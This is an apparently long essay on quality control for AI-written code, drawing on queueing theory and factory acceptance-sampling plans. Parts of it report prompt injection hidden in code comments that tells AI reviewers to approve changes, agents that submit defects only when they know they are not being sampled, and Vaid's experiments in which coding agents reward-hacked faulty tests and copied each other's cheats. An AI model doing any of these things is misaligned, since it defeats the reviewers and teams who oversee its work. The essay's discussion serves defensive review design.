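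That verification takes up some of the time the AI reviewer saves. Opus 5 made about six comments per PR in CRBugBench. A person who spends a minute on each uses up the 6 minutes the rule allows for human review.

The survey also can't show how often the same model writes and reviews a pull request, because one product may use several models. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that public records seldom reveal the underlying model. It proposes planting known defects in realistic pull requests to compare reviewers that share the author's model with independent ones.

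### The argument for ending human review

In *The End of Code Review* (June 2026), Monperrus argues that human code review is no longer necessary for quality control. The paper presents no new data. Its argument has three premises: agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost, human review of agents' code gives little real assurance and can't keep up with the volume, and the cost of human review now exceeds its benefit for routine changes. Monperrus would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, regulated code, and cases where an agent reports that it is uncertain.

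The claim about purposes is strongest for finding defects. CRBugBench, published four months later, supports it for open-source code, where the best AI reviewer found more of the known bugs than people had. But people and AI together found 82.1% of them, compared with 71.9% for AI alone, and people were better at maintainability.

Monperrus proposes that agents share knowledge by writing explanations and summaries when a change merges. These only help if someone reads and understands them. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them with a weaker understanding of the code. Most of the advantage disappeared when people had to extend the code without the agent.

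There is good evidence that human review often provides less assurance than it appears to. In the LeadDev survey, 58% of respondents said they understand the intent of AI-generated code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Still, people had caught about a third of the bugs that the best AI reviewer missed in CRBugBench. Monperrus argues that review relies on an independent check. This is a stronger argument against AI reviewers than against human ones, because a person is less likely than a second copy of the coding model to share its blind spots.

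Whether human review is worth its cost depends on the team. For the example team, it stops being worth it once an AI reviewer's catch rate reaches some point between 47% and 74%. The better AI reviewers fall within that range, so Monperrus may be right about that team's routine changes. Reviewers' time is also limited, but a team can respond by reading less of each change or fewer changes, without giving up human review.

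### Replies to the argument

An AI reviewer can't check a change against a requirement that nobody wrote down. Monperrus accepts this and makes an exception for changes that depend on requirements the agents haven't seen. But the team has to recognise those changes in advance, and the agent may guess at the missing requirement and report no problem. Clearer written requirements would help both human and AI reviewers. *The Specification as Quality Gate* describes an industrial trial in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it worked from specifications written by people.

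AI reviewers can also approve a defective change without noticing anything wrong. To reduce this risk, Monperrus suggests requiring several independent agents to all agree on a change, and training them to admit uncertainty. Several agents do catch more defects than one, but the overlap between Opus and Haiku shows that the gain can be smaller than it would be if the agents were independent. Escalating only when agents are unsure would also miss many errors. In Shen and colleagues' study, 106 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch raised no concern. Monperrus also proposes specialised AI security reviewers for security flaws that author and reviewer are both prone to miss, but these wouldn't necessarily catch a shared misunderstanding such as the wrong time zone for invoices.

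An attacker can exploit a weakness that AI reviewers share. Monperrus warns that someone could hide instructions in a comment or variable name telling an AI reviewer to approve the change, and that no defence fully prevents this. Adding more AI reviewers may not help if the same trick works on all of them.

Accountability is a weaker reason to keep people reading every change. Osmani wrote in January that teams should use review for "risk, intent, and accountability" and expect authors to supply evidence that their code works. But a person can answer for a change without reviewing it. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and only 14% named the person who approved it.

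Rare, severe defects are the strongest reason to keep human review. In the example, an escaped defect leads to 600 minutes of lost time, and people should stop reading changes when the AI reviewer leaves an error rate of 4% and the remaining defects take 30 minutes to find. If the loss is 6,000 minutes, the break-even error rate falls to 0.5%, and the best human review at a 4% error rate takes about an hour. Monperrus's exception for high-risk changes fits this result, but a team can apply it only if it knows which changes are high-risk. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said that reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

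## What happens when reviewers are overloaded

The review-time rule counts an hour of reading as an hour of one person's work. This undercounts the delay when other changes are waiting, because every minute a reviewer spends on one change holds up all the changes behind it. Authors then return to work they have half forgotten, and newer changes may conflict with the one that is waiting. One developer quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) could produce five PRs a day but felt held back by handling feedback, re-queuing builds and "babysitting the pull requests".

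### How waiting depends on load and variation

Utilisation is the share of reviewers' working time that incoming work takes up. If changes arrived at even intervals and all took equally long to review, a reviewer could work at 95% utilisation and no change would wait. Real changes arrive in clusters, and a reviewer can't use the idle time between clusters to review changes that haven't arrived yet.

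The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which dates from the early 1930s, gives the average wait when changes arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in order of arrival:

W = λ × E[S²] / (2 × (1 − u)), where u = λ × E[S]

Here λ is the number of changes arriving per minute, S is the minutes of work on one change, E[ ] means the average, and u is the utilisation. As u approaches 1, the wait grows without limit.

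The wait also depends on the second moment, E[S²], which is the average of the squared review times. A 40-minute review is twice as likely as a 20-minute one to be under way when a new change arrives, and the new change then waits twice as long for it to finish. If every review takes 20 minutes, the second moment is 400. If half take 5 minutes and half take 35, the average is still 20, but the second moment is 625 and waits are 56% longer.

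If a reviewer spends 20 minutes on every change, the average wait for a review to start is 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 90 minutes at 90%, and 190 minutes at 95%. At 90%, each extra second spent reviewing a change adds about 50 seconds to the average wait. Even if the team counts 50 minutes of waiting as only one minute of work, each extra hour of review is then equivalent to about two hours of work.

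The review-time rule still works if the team multiplies the break-even error rate by this price. At a price of 2, the running example's rate rises from 2.6% to 5.3%, and the best review length falls from 20 minutes to about 10. But shorter reviews shorten the queue, which lowers the price. If other people deal with the escaped defects, the best balance is a 17-minute review at a price of about 1.2. The average wait then drops from 90 minutes to 30, while escaped defects rise from 26 to about 31 per 1,000 changes.

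### Faster work with longer queues

*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) applies the formula to teams that use AI. In its main example, a task takes one hour by hand on average. With AI, a person spends half an hour checking a draft. In 15% of cases, an error gets through and the same team must repair it, which takes 2.3 hours on average. The total is 0.85 hours per task, so AI saves time.

But the AI route is much less predictable. Its variance divided by the square of its average is 1.25, compared with 0.10 by hand. This raises the second moment by almost half, even though the average is lower.

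| Tasks arriving per hour | Average wait by hand | Average wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 0.76 | 105 minutes | 105 minutes |
| 0.9 | 297 minutes | 187 minutes |

Below 0.76 tasks an hour, AI makes tasks wait longer. Above that rate, a team working by hand is so close to its limit that the time AI saves matters more than the variation it adds.

The harm in this example is small. The table shows only the wait before someone starts the task. When the work itself is included, the AI route is slower only at arrival rates between about 0.48 and 0.67, and by little more than a minute. The difference could be much larger if repairs were rarer but took longer.

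AI can also help an overloaded team keep up. If 1.05 tasks arrived an hour, people working by hand would fall steadily further behind, but sending about a third of the tasks through AI would stabilise the queue. Above 1.18 tasks an hour, even sending every task through AI wouldn't be enough. Bartolucci and Vivo hold the arrival rate fixed, but agents tend to raise it. An 18% increase in tasks would use up the whole saving in this example. At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of PRs per reviewer roughly doubled.

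### Why congestion can reduce checking

In the second part of the model, reviewers glance at each AI draft, estimate the chance that it contains an error, and decide how long to check it. The best rule has the same form as the review-time rule, with a reviewer's time valued by how much using it delays other tasks. Drafts below a certain risk of error pass unchecked, and that threshold rises in proportion to the delay.

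Bartolucci and Vivo compare two workloads with the same arrival rate but a larger share of risky drafts in the second. Risky drafts need more checking and more repairs, so the queue grows and reviewers' time becomes scarcer. The risk of error below which a draft gets no check rises from 10.6% in the first workload to 32.9% in the second. The check for a draft with a 20% risk drops from 19 minutes to none, and the check for one with a 50% risk drops from 47 minutes to 13.

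The reviewers in this model check each draft less because their time has become scarce, not because they are lazy or complacent. This happens just when risky drafts are more common.

In *Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun (2013) had earlier reached a similar result, that experts who run a series of imperfect tests on each customer should settle for less certainty as the queue grows. But people don't follow such rules closely. In the laboratory experiment in *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion*, participants stopped testing too early when the queue was short and too late when it was long. Real reviewers may therefore respond less to congestion than the model predicts.

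Field evidence from patent offices suggests that reviewers check less thoroughly when they have less time. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through promotions that reduced their time per application. Afterwards, the examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, though greater experience could explain part of the change. For code, the evidence comes from developers' own reports. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, developers said that the size and number of AI-driven PRs strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews.

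### When escaped defects return to the same team

The threshold rule counts the delay that checking causes, but not the delay that later repairs cause. In the two-workload example, the same team takes 1.5 hours on average to repair an escaped error, and other tasks have to wait during that time too. Giving this delay the same weight per hour as the delay from checking would lower the higher threshold from 0.33 to about 0.17.

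This changes the advice for the running example. Suppose five people with a combined 800 working hours a month do all the reviewing and repairs, including ten hours for each escaped defect. The table treats them as a single reviewer who works five times as fast.

| Review time per change | Work per change, including repairs | Utilisation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 125% | grows without limit |
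| 10 minutes | 42 minutes | 88% | 5.6 hours |
| 20 minutes | 38 minutes | 79% | 1.8 hours |
| 30 minutes | 41 minutes | 85% | 1.5 hours |
| 40 minutes | 47 minutes | 98% | 7.6 hours |

If this team tried to clear its queue by cutting reviews from 20 minutes to 10, the average wait would triple, because 25 more defects per 1,000 changes would come back as ten-hour repairs. Thirty-minute reviews take more work in total than 20-minute ones, but the average wait is slightly shorter because they leave fewer long repairs.

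A long review queue is therefore a reason to shorten reviews mainly when someone else has to deal with the defects that reviewers miss. A team in that position can shorten its own queue by passing work on to customers or other teams. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI will look cheaper than it is if an organisation doesn't count that work.

### Staffing and the order of work

In the running example, 20-minute reviews add up to 330 hours of reading a month. Two people who each work 160 hours a month can't quite cover that, so their queue would grow every month. Three people would be busy 69% of the time and could handle several changes arriving close together. Reviewers need some idle time to keep waits short, and a manager who fills all of it with other work will lengthen the queue.

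Hiring more reviewers doesn't always help. According to *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion*, adding capacity can increase congestion when workers decide how much time to give a task. Hiring also does little if the new reviewers can't do the work that few people can do, such as approving changes that need a senior engineer.

Changing the order of work is a cheaper option. Scully and Harchol-Balter explain in *How to Schedule Near-Optimally under Real-World Constraints* (2021) that when a queue runs in order of arrival, many small jobs can get stuck behind one very large one. If the job with the least work remaining always goes first, variation in job size raises the average completion time much less. The size of a diff is a rough estimate of the work. A team could also assign long repairs to one person while the others keep reviewing, though everyone may have to help if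 the live product is failing.

Software can also take the queue into account when selecting work for human review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris, 2024) presents an algorithm that selects social media posts for review by weighing the harm from leaving a post unreviewed against the delay that another review would cause. A team could use the same approach for code if it could estimate the risk of each change.

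### Limits on open changes

Some open-source projects limit the pull requests (PRs) they accept. Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three open at once, and pocketbase temporarily stopped accepting PRs from outsiders, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). GitHub introduced a built-in cap on open PRs in June 2026, according to *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026). Contributors who reach the cap can't open another PR until one is closed or merged. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust.

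Developers merged about 25 million pull requests (PRs) on GitHub in January 2023 and now merge more than 90 million a month. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* explains that PRs opened by an AI agent count towards the limit of the person using it. A maintainer of the package manager Homebrew welcomed the limit because enthusiastic users had been submitting many PRs that needed nearly identical reviews.

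In a stable queue, the average number of open changes equals the number arriving per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays open. If the example team receives and finishes 50 changes per working day and never has more than 100 open, changes stay open for an average of at most two working days.

A cap doesn't add reviewing time, so if authors still want to submit as many changes, the excess waits before submission. The cap reduces the load only if authors drop their less valuable changes, which they can often identify better than reviewers can. *To Ban or not to Ban* (2026) points out that a cap shifts waiting and inconvenience to contributors, especially newcomers. Companies would usually need their own rule, since GitHub's cap doesn't apply to people with write access. A limit per developer that covers all of their agents would stop one person from filling the queue by starting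 more agents.

### How far to trust the model

Bartolucci and Vivo treat the whole team as one pool of attention, but if one of five people spends ten hours on a repair, the other four can go on reviewing. A standard approximation for five separate reviewers gives waits up to a third shorter in the running example, though 10-minute reviews still lead to far longer waits than 20-minute ones. The pooled model underestimates waits if only one or two people can approve certain changes.

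It also assumes that changes arrive independently. Agents that work overnight may all submit in the morning, and such bursts lengthen the queue, as variable review times do. When reviewers are busy and every review takes equally long, doubling the standard deviation of the gaps between arrivals roughly quadruples the wait, if the average gap stays the same.

Very long repairs are a more basic problem. *On Large Delays in Multi-Server Queues with Heavy Tails* (Foss and Korshunov, 2011) explains that with a single reviewer, the average wait is finite only if the second moment of the repair time (the average of its square) is finite. Suppose the chance that a repair takes longer than x hours falls in proportion to 1/x^a for large x, where a is the tail index. If a is 2 or less, the second moment is infinite, so the average wait is infinite even if the reviewer has plenty of spare time.

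Spare reviewers relax this condition, because a very long wait then requires several very long repairs at once. Foss and Korshunov's results imply that if five people have between three and four people's worth of work, the average wait is finite as long as a is above 1.5. With more than four people's worth, a has to be above 2. Scully, Harchol-Balter and Scheller-Wolf (2019) show in *Simple Near-Optimal Scheduling for the M/G/1* that working in order of arrival can be infinitely worse than the best order. No real repair lasts forever, so real averages are finite, but they may depend mostly on a few repairs longer than any the team has seen.

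Bartolucci and Vivo chose their numbers for illustration and didn't fit the model to data from a real team. A team could test the model by recording when each change arrives, how long people spend reviewing it, and how much work it causes later. Bartolucci and Vivo expect the variation in total work per change to be the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on rare repairs that may not appear for months.

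## Reviewing a sample instead of every change

A team short of reviewers can spend less time on each change or review fewer changes. Factory engineers have studied the second option for a century, since testing every part takes labour and letting bad parts through leads to repairs later. They worked out when to test everything, nothing or a random sample. Much of that work applies to code, provided the team allows for the defects its reviewers miss.

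### Deming's all-or-none rule

The statistician W. Edwards Deming argued in his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis* that a factory with a stable, known error rate should test either every part or none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) sets out the reasoning. Testing one part costs k1, and a bad part that ends up in a finished product costs k2 to take out and repair. If a share p of the parts is bad, testing them all costs k1 per part, and testing none costs p × k2 per part on average. The factory has to replace a bad part in either case, so that cost cancels out. Testing everything is therefore cheaper when

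p > k1/k2

If the factory tests a random share s of the parts, its cost per part is s × k1 + (1 − s) × p × k2. Each extra test changes this cost by the same amount, so if one test saves money, testing every part saves the most, and if it loses money, testing none is cheapest. A random sample is never cheaper than the better of those two options.

In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid 30 cents to test a circuit and $30 to repair a set with a bad one, so the break-even rate, k1/k2, was 1%. The company tested every circuit even though only 0.015% were bad, which wasted almost 30 cents per circuit, or nearly $18 for a television with 60 circuits. In another example, a department store paid 25 cents to check a transaction and $500 to correct a mistake later. One transaction in 1,000 was wrong, twice the break-even rate of 0.05%, so checking them all cost the store the least.

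Deming's rule assumes that a test finds every bad part. A code reviewer who spends v minutes on a change finds only a share F(v) of the defects, and each one found saves L − R. The review is worthwhile when

q > v/(F(v) × (L − R))

In the running example, a 20-minute review finds 74% of defects, so it saves time only if the error rate is above 20/(0.74 × 570), or 4.8%. This is higher than the break-even error rate q* of 2.6%, below which even the first minute of reading takes more time than it saves. Between 2.6% and 4.8%, a shorter review is better than a 20-minute one or none. A team that spends 20 minutes on every change it reviews loses 22 minutes for each review it skips when the error rate is 10%, and wastes about 12 minutes on each review it does when the rate is 2%.

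### Why sampling still has a place

The rule only works if the team knows its error rate and the rate is stable. For today's agents, a plausible error rate after tests is 5% to 30%, a range that starts just above the 4.8% threshold. An AI reviewer that catches 60% of the defects would lower the range to 2% to 12%, so the team couldn't tell whether its rate was above or below the threshold.

Reviewing every change also lets a team notice when its agents improve, because reviewers find fewer defects, and the team can then cut back. A team that reviews nothing may first learn that its agents have gotten worse from a customer's complaint. SPC for Excel therefore adds to Deming's rule the caution that a factory that has stopped routine inspection should still inspect enough to know that its supplier's process is stable.

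Reviewing a sample for this purpose takes more time overall than reviewing every change or reviewing none, whichever is better, but it lets the team find out when the better option has changed. If the example team's error rate is 2% and it reviews one change in ten for 20 minutes each, it loses about 19 hours a month compared with reviewing none. If the rate then rises to 10% and the team doesn't notice, it loses about 330 hours a month by not reviewing the other 900 changes.

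### Accepting or rejecting a whole batch

Acceptance sampling means checking a random part of a batch to decide whether to accept the whole. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, designed it to protect buyers from bad batches with as little inspection as possible. An inspector checks n items and accepts the batch if at most c of them are bad. Otherwise the inspector sends the batch back or checks the rest of it.

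An operating characteristic curve gives the chance of accepting a batch at each error rate. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* includes a plan for batches of 1,000, the number of changes the example team receives in a month. The inspector checks 134 items and accepts the batch if three or fewer are bad. This plan accepts 97% of batches in which 1% of the items are bad, but only 8% of batches in which 5% are.

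A two-stage plan gives almost the same protection with less work. The inspector first checks 88 items. If at most one is bad, the inspector accepts the batch, and if four or more are bad, the inspector rejects it. If two or three are bad, the inspector checks another 88 and accepts the batch if the two samples contain no more than four bad items in total. When 1% of the items are bad, this takes about 106 checks on average.

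Both plans protect a software team less than the textbook figures suggest. If reviewers find only 74% of the defects in the changes they read, the 134-item plan accepts about a quarter of the batches with a 5% error rate, instead of 8% of them. The team can correct for this by lowering c or reading more changes, but it first has to know what share of defects its reviewers miss.

The usual quality target, the "acceptable quality level" or AQL, is the highest share of bad items at which a sampling plan will still pass 95% of batches (Baudin, 2017, *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*). Because of the name, many buyers assume that it limits the share of bad items they will receive, but a plan with an AQL of 1% may still pass half the batches in which 10% of the items are bad.

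Factories get a stronger guarantee when inspectors check every item in a rejected batch and replace the bad ones. The average outgoing quality is the share of bad items that remains after inspection, averaged over many batches. This share is low when the incoming batches are good, and also when they are very bad, since inspectors then check nearly everything. It is highest in between. For a plan that checks 50 items from a batch of 2,000 and accepts the batch if no more than two are bad, the chapter puts the highest share at about 2.7%.

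This guarantee fails for code because full review misses some defects, and more get through as the agents err more often. If 20-minute reviews miss 26% of defects, a fully reviewed batch has defects in 2.6% of its changes when the agents' error rate is 10%, and in 5.3% when it is 20%.

### Choosing a sample by its cost

When every change has the same independent chance of a defect, the sample contains no information about the changes nobody has read. Even if reviewers find four defects in a batch's sample, the unread changes in that batch are no more likely to have defects than those in any other. Acceptance sampling can save money only if the chance of a defect differs from batch to batch.

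The Danish statistician Anders Hald developed Bayesian sampling plans for that case. They use the probability of each error rate to minimise the expected cost of inspection and wrong decisions. In the simplest version, each batch comes from either a good process or a bad one. If both processes have error rates below the break-even rate, accepting everything without inspection is cheapest. If the break-even rate lies between the two error rates, sampling can be cheaper than both of Deming's extremes.

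Suppose the example team's agents have an error rate of 2% in four months out of five and 10% in the fifth, perhaps because of a faulty update. The average is 3.6%, below the 4.8% threshold, so a team that knew only the average would review nothing. It would do better to review 80 random changes each month, and to review all the others if reviewers found more than three defects.

| Policy | Average cost per change |
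|---|---|
| Review every change | 26.5 minutes |
| Review nothing | 21.6 minutes |
| Review 80, then the rest if more than three have defects | 18.8 minutes |
| Review everything in bad months only, if the team knew which they were | 17.2 minutes |

The sample saves about 46 hours a month compared with no review, even though reviewers miss a quarter of the defects and the plan misses 15% of the bad months. For large batches, the best sample size grows only with the logarithm of the batch size, so a team with ten times as many changes wouldn't need ten times as many reviews.

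Factories rarely used these plans, for reasons given in *Single Sampling Inspection Plans with Specified Acceptance Probability and Minimum Average Costs*, a University of Copenhagen report from the 1960s. The mathematics was difficult, and factories often lacked good information about their costs and the range of quality to expect. When the cheapest plan involved no sampling, they also had no samples with which to check its assumptions. The report proposes requiring a minimum level of protection and then finding the cheapest plan that provides it. Computers can now do the mathematics, but a software team has the same trouble estimating its escape cost and how often its agents get worse.

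A batch plan also delays work. The team must hold all the changes until reviewers finish the sample, or merge them first and search the codebase for defects if the batch fails. Weekly or daily batches shorten the delay, but each batch needs its own sample.

### Tightened and reduced inspection

Most manufacturers used a simpler system that adjusts inspection according to recent results. The US Department of Defense published it in 1963 as Military Standard 105D. Brown and Rutemiller's *A Cost Analysis of Sampling Inspection under Military Standard 105D* cites an estimate that more than 13,000 industrial plants were involved with it as buyers or sellers. Reduced inspection uses a much smaller sample than normal inspection. Tightened inspection usually keeps the sample the same size but allows fewer bad items.

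| Current level | Next level | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reduced | Ten accepted batches in a row, few bad items in total, and steady production |
| Normal | Tightened | Two rejections in the last five batches |
| Reduced | Normal | One batch with too many bad items |
| Tightened | Normal | Five accepted batches in a row |
| Tightened | No more sampling | Ten batches in a row at the tightened level |

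In the last case, the supplier must improve the process before sampling can resume. For a coding agent, this could mean not assigning it a type of work until someone has changed its instructions or its model. Trust also takes longer to earn than to lose under these rules, which fits the finding that trusting an agent too much does more harm than trusting it too little.

The standard doesn't take costs into account. *Tables for Determining Expected Cost Per Unit under MIL-STD-105D Single Sampling Schemes* (Brown and Rutemiller, 1974) works through an example with batches of 100 items, 4% of them bad. Testing an item costs $1.80 in a sample and $1.20 in a full inspection. Replacing a bad item costs $10 if an inspector finds it and $30 if it turns up later. Sampling under the standard costs $1.36 per item, compared with $1.60 for full inspection. With no inspection, the factory would pay 4%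 of $30, or $1.20 per item. So as long as the error rate stays at 4%, sampling costs 16 cents more per item than no inspection, in exchange for protection against a rise in errors.

A software team that treated each week's changes as a batch would need ten good weeks before it could reduce its sample, and the agent might be running on a new model by then.

### Dodge's continuous plan

In 1943 Dodge published a sampling plan that doesn't need batches, so it suits code changes that arrive one at a time. Reviewers start by checking every change. After i changes in a row without a defect, they switch to checking a random fraction f of changes. When they find a defect, they go back to checking every change until i in a row are clean.

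Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives the average length of each phase. Full checking lasts for (1 − (1 − q)^i)/(q × (1 − q)^i) changes, and sampling lasts for 1/(f × q). Together they give the share of changes that reviewers check in the long run:

share checked = f/(f + (1 − f) × (1 − q)^i)

Suppose the example team sets i to 50 and f to 10%. If the error rate is 2% and reviewers miss nothing, each period of full checking lasts 87 changes on average and each period of sampling lasts 500, so reviewers check 23% of all changes. At an error rate of 10%, clean runs of 50 are so rare that full checking lasts about 1,930 changes and sampling only 100, so reviewers check 96%. The team doesn't have to know its error rate, because the defects reviewers find shift it towards full checking when errors are common and towards sampling when they are rare.

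The plan is more lenient when reviewers miss defects, because a change with an unnoticed defect counts as clean. The costs in the table assume 20-minute reviews that find 74% of defects.

| Error rate | Share checked if reviewers find every defect | Share checked if they find 74% | Cost per change: no review | Cost per change: all reviewed | Cost per change: Dodge's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
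| 2% | 23% | 19% | 12 minutes | 24 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 5% | 59% | 42% | 30 minutes | 29 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 10% | 96% | 84% | 60 minutes | 38 minutes | 42 minutes |

At each of these error rates, either no review or full review is at least as good as Dodge's plan. But a team that thinks 2% and 10% are equally likely can expect to lose 36 minutes per change with no review, 31 with full review and 28 with Dodge's plan. If it knew the rate, it could expect to lose 25. Compared with full review, the plan therefore saves about half of the time the team loses by not knowing the rate.

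These are long-run averages, and a team may not make enough changes for them to hold. Mayureesawan (2014) simulated the plan in *A Study of the Effect of Length of Production Line* and found that the formulas were accurate at every setting tested only for runs of at least 2,000 items. The example team would take two months to make that many changes. Over shorter periods, the share of changes that reviewers check could be well above or below the formula's value.

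Frequent switching is another practical problem, because one defect can multiply the reviewers' work by ten. Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, later proposed a version called CSP-2, in which inspectors return to full checking only if they find a second bad item among the next k they sample. Since this reacts slowly when quality suddenly drops, they added CSP-3, in which inspectors also check the next four items after finding a bad one. The CSP-3 rule seems sensible for code, where a defect in one change often makes defects in related changes more likely.

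### What happens when errors are not independent

Dodge's formulas assume statistical control, which *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines as every item having the same chance of a defect, regardless of which other items are defective. Under that assumption, and with reviewers who miss nothing, the plan with i = 50 and f = 10% lets defects through in at most 2.2% of changes on average, with the worst case at an error rate of about 4%. *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* (Lieberman, 1953) proves that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control, which is 15% for these settings.

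The 15% comes from imagining an "evil demon" who controls the process and knows when inspectors are sampling. The demon submits 50 perfect changes during full checking, and then only defective ones. With one change in ten under review, a reviewer finds a defect after ten changes on average, so nine defective changes get through in every 60, or 15%. Hryniewicz notes that critics consider this case hardly realistic for factories. It is more realistic for a coding agent that can tell when people are checking its work. A team can reduce the risk by waiting until the agent has submitted its changes before randomly picking which ones to review, and by not telling the agent whether the plan is in its full-checking or sampling phase.

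Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz designed plans whose limit on escaped defects holds however the process behaves. Girshick's *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (1948) describes a simple version. The example team could divide its 1,000 monthly changes into 100 groups of ten and review one random change from each group. After finding a third defect, reviewers would check every change in the remaining groups. For each defect the sample catches, about nine others go unread on average. Since the sample catches at most three, no more than 27 defects escape per 1,000 changes on average, even if an adversary places them. Like Dodge's limit, this one requires reviewers to catch every defect in the changes they read.

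A limit on the average defect rate still allows bad stretches. Girshick notes that someone deliberately arranging the defects could bunch them together, and the resulting swings in quality would cancel much of the benefit of a good average. The US Census Bureau used a similar plan to control errors in coding and punching cards. That clerical work is closer to writing software than manufacturing is, since its errors come from people's judgement and habits.

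### Cheating that spreads between agents

Coding agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit an honest solution or report the test, but were told not to write code just to pass it.

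In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Others worked in teams with a shared record of their teammates' code, where each submission was labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat reduced the copying but didn't stop it. Vaid added an AI reviewer that approved only 1 of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record still cheated. In another experiment, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. One likely reason copying continued is that a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test.

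The cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. After three further rounds, 12% of agents were cheating in networks where honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% in networks without warnings.

These results may not apply to every team. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task contained a faulty test, while real tasks often have none. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In the networks, none of the agents cheated on a second problem. But even occasional copying breaks the assumption that defects are independent, and so do more ordinary causes, such as a misleading instruction that many agents read.

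Because defects can cluster, a team should spread its sample across sessions, agents and sets of instructions, which gives far more information for the same effort. Suppose the 1,000 monthly changes come from 100 agent sessions of ten changes each, and every change in ten of those sessions is defective, for an error rate of 10%. Suppose also that reviewers notice every defect in what they read. If they read all 50 changes from five random sessions, they have a 58% chance of seeing no defects. If they instead read one change from each of 50 random sessions, that chance falls below 0.1%.

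Once reviewers find a defect, checking all the related work is better than sampling it. Under CSP-5, a plan proposed by Derman and colleagues, inspectors who find a bad item check the whole segment it came from. A software team could likewise review everything else from the same session, along with the work of any agents that had read the faulty change. Vaid's results suggest that the team should also remove a cheat from the agents' shared record, because labeling it as rejected offers little protection.

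### What a clean sample proves

A reviewer who checks n random changes and finds no defects can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true error rate is q, the chance of finding no defects in n changes is (1 − q)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/q.

The example team needs about 112 clean reviews to support the claim that its error rate is below the break-even rate of 2.63%. At 20 minutes each, those reviews take 37 hours. To support a claim of fewer than one defect in 10,000 changes, the team needs about 30,000 clean reviews. That is every change its agents submit in two and a half years, and reading them takes 10,000 hours. Sampling can therefore show that routine errors are uncommon, but it can't rule out a rare catastrophe.

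Both numbers are correct only if reviewers notice every defect. If they notice 74% of defects, the team needs about 153 clean reviews for the first claim and about 41,000 for the second. If reviewers approve changes without reading them, no number of clean reviews supports either claim.

The test is also hard to pass. If the true error rate is 2%, low enough for the team to stop reviewing, the team has only a 10% chance of 112 clean reviews in a row, even with perfect reviewers. A team that required this would usually keep reviewing when it could have stopped. The extra reviewing does little harm at error rates near q*, where the cheapest review is short.

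A team that only wants to minimise its average cost can act on less evidence. Baudin uses Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting the next result from a run of past ones. If all error rates seemed equally likely at first, the chance of a defect in the next change after n clean reviews is 1/(n + 2). This chance drops below q* after 37 clean reviews, or after about 50 if reviewers find 74% of defects. The stricter standard of 95% confidence makes more sense if the team plans to stop reviewing altogether, because it could not use later samples to correct a mistake.

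At very low error rates, sampling catches few of the remaining defects. Baudin describes a factory that receives 1,000 parts a day and has found three bad ones in its first million. With no inspection, a day's delivery is free of bad parts 99.6% of the time. To raise this to 99.8%, inspectors would have to check 510 of the 1,000 parts. But a single bad part would be strong evidence that the supplier's process had changed, and Baudin recommends inspecting everything until the cause is clear.

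### Where code differs from factory parts

The rule of three applies only to changes like those in the sample. Factory parts from one production line are meant to be identical, but a month of code changes may include spelling corrections, a new report and a rewritten payment system. If 100 of the 112 clean reviews were of small text changes, the team would know little about its payment code. To make the same claim separately about five types of work, the team would need 112 clean reviews of each.

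The agent also changes. A new model, different instructions or access to a new tool can alter its error rate, and earlier reviews then no longer measure the current rate. A team that samples 10% of 1,000 monthly changes takes about five weeks to collect 112 reviews, so if its agents change every month, it never collects that many reviews of the same version. The team could return to full review after each major update, as Dodge's plan does after a defect, or keep the old model on some of the work while it tests the new one.

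A factory inspector can also usually tell whether a part is good by measuring it. Code reviewers often disagree, and some defects only appear when the change runs alongside other code, so the defect counts behind all these plans are less reliable in software. A team that switches between full review and sampling after a single finding should first agree on what counts as a defect, because otherwise one strict reviewer could keep it at full review indefinitely.

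A software team can keep a complete record of how each change came about, including which model wrote it, what instructions the agent had and which files it read. After finding a defect, reviewers can use that record to look for others with the same cause. This is an advantage over manufacturing, where a factory that buys mixed parts from a supplier often can't tell in what order they were made.

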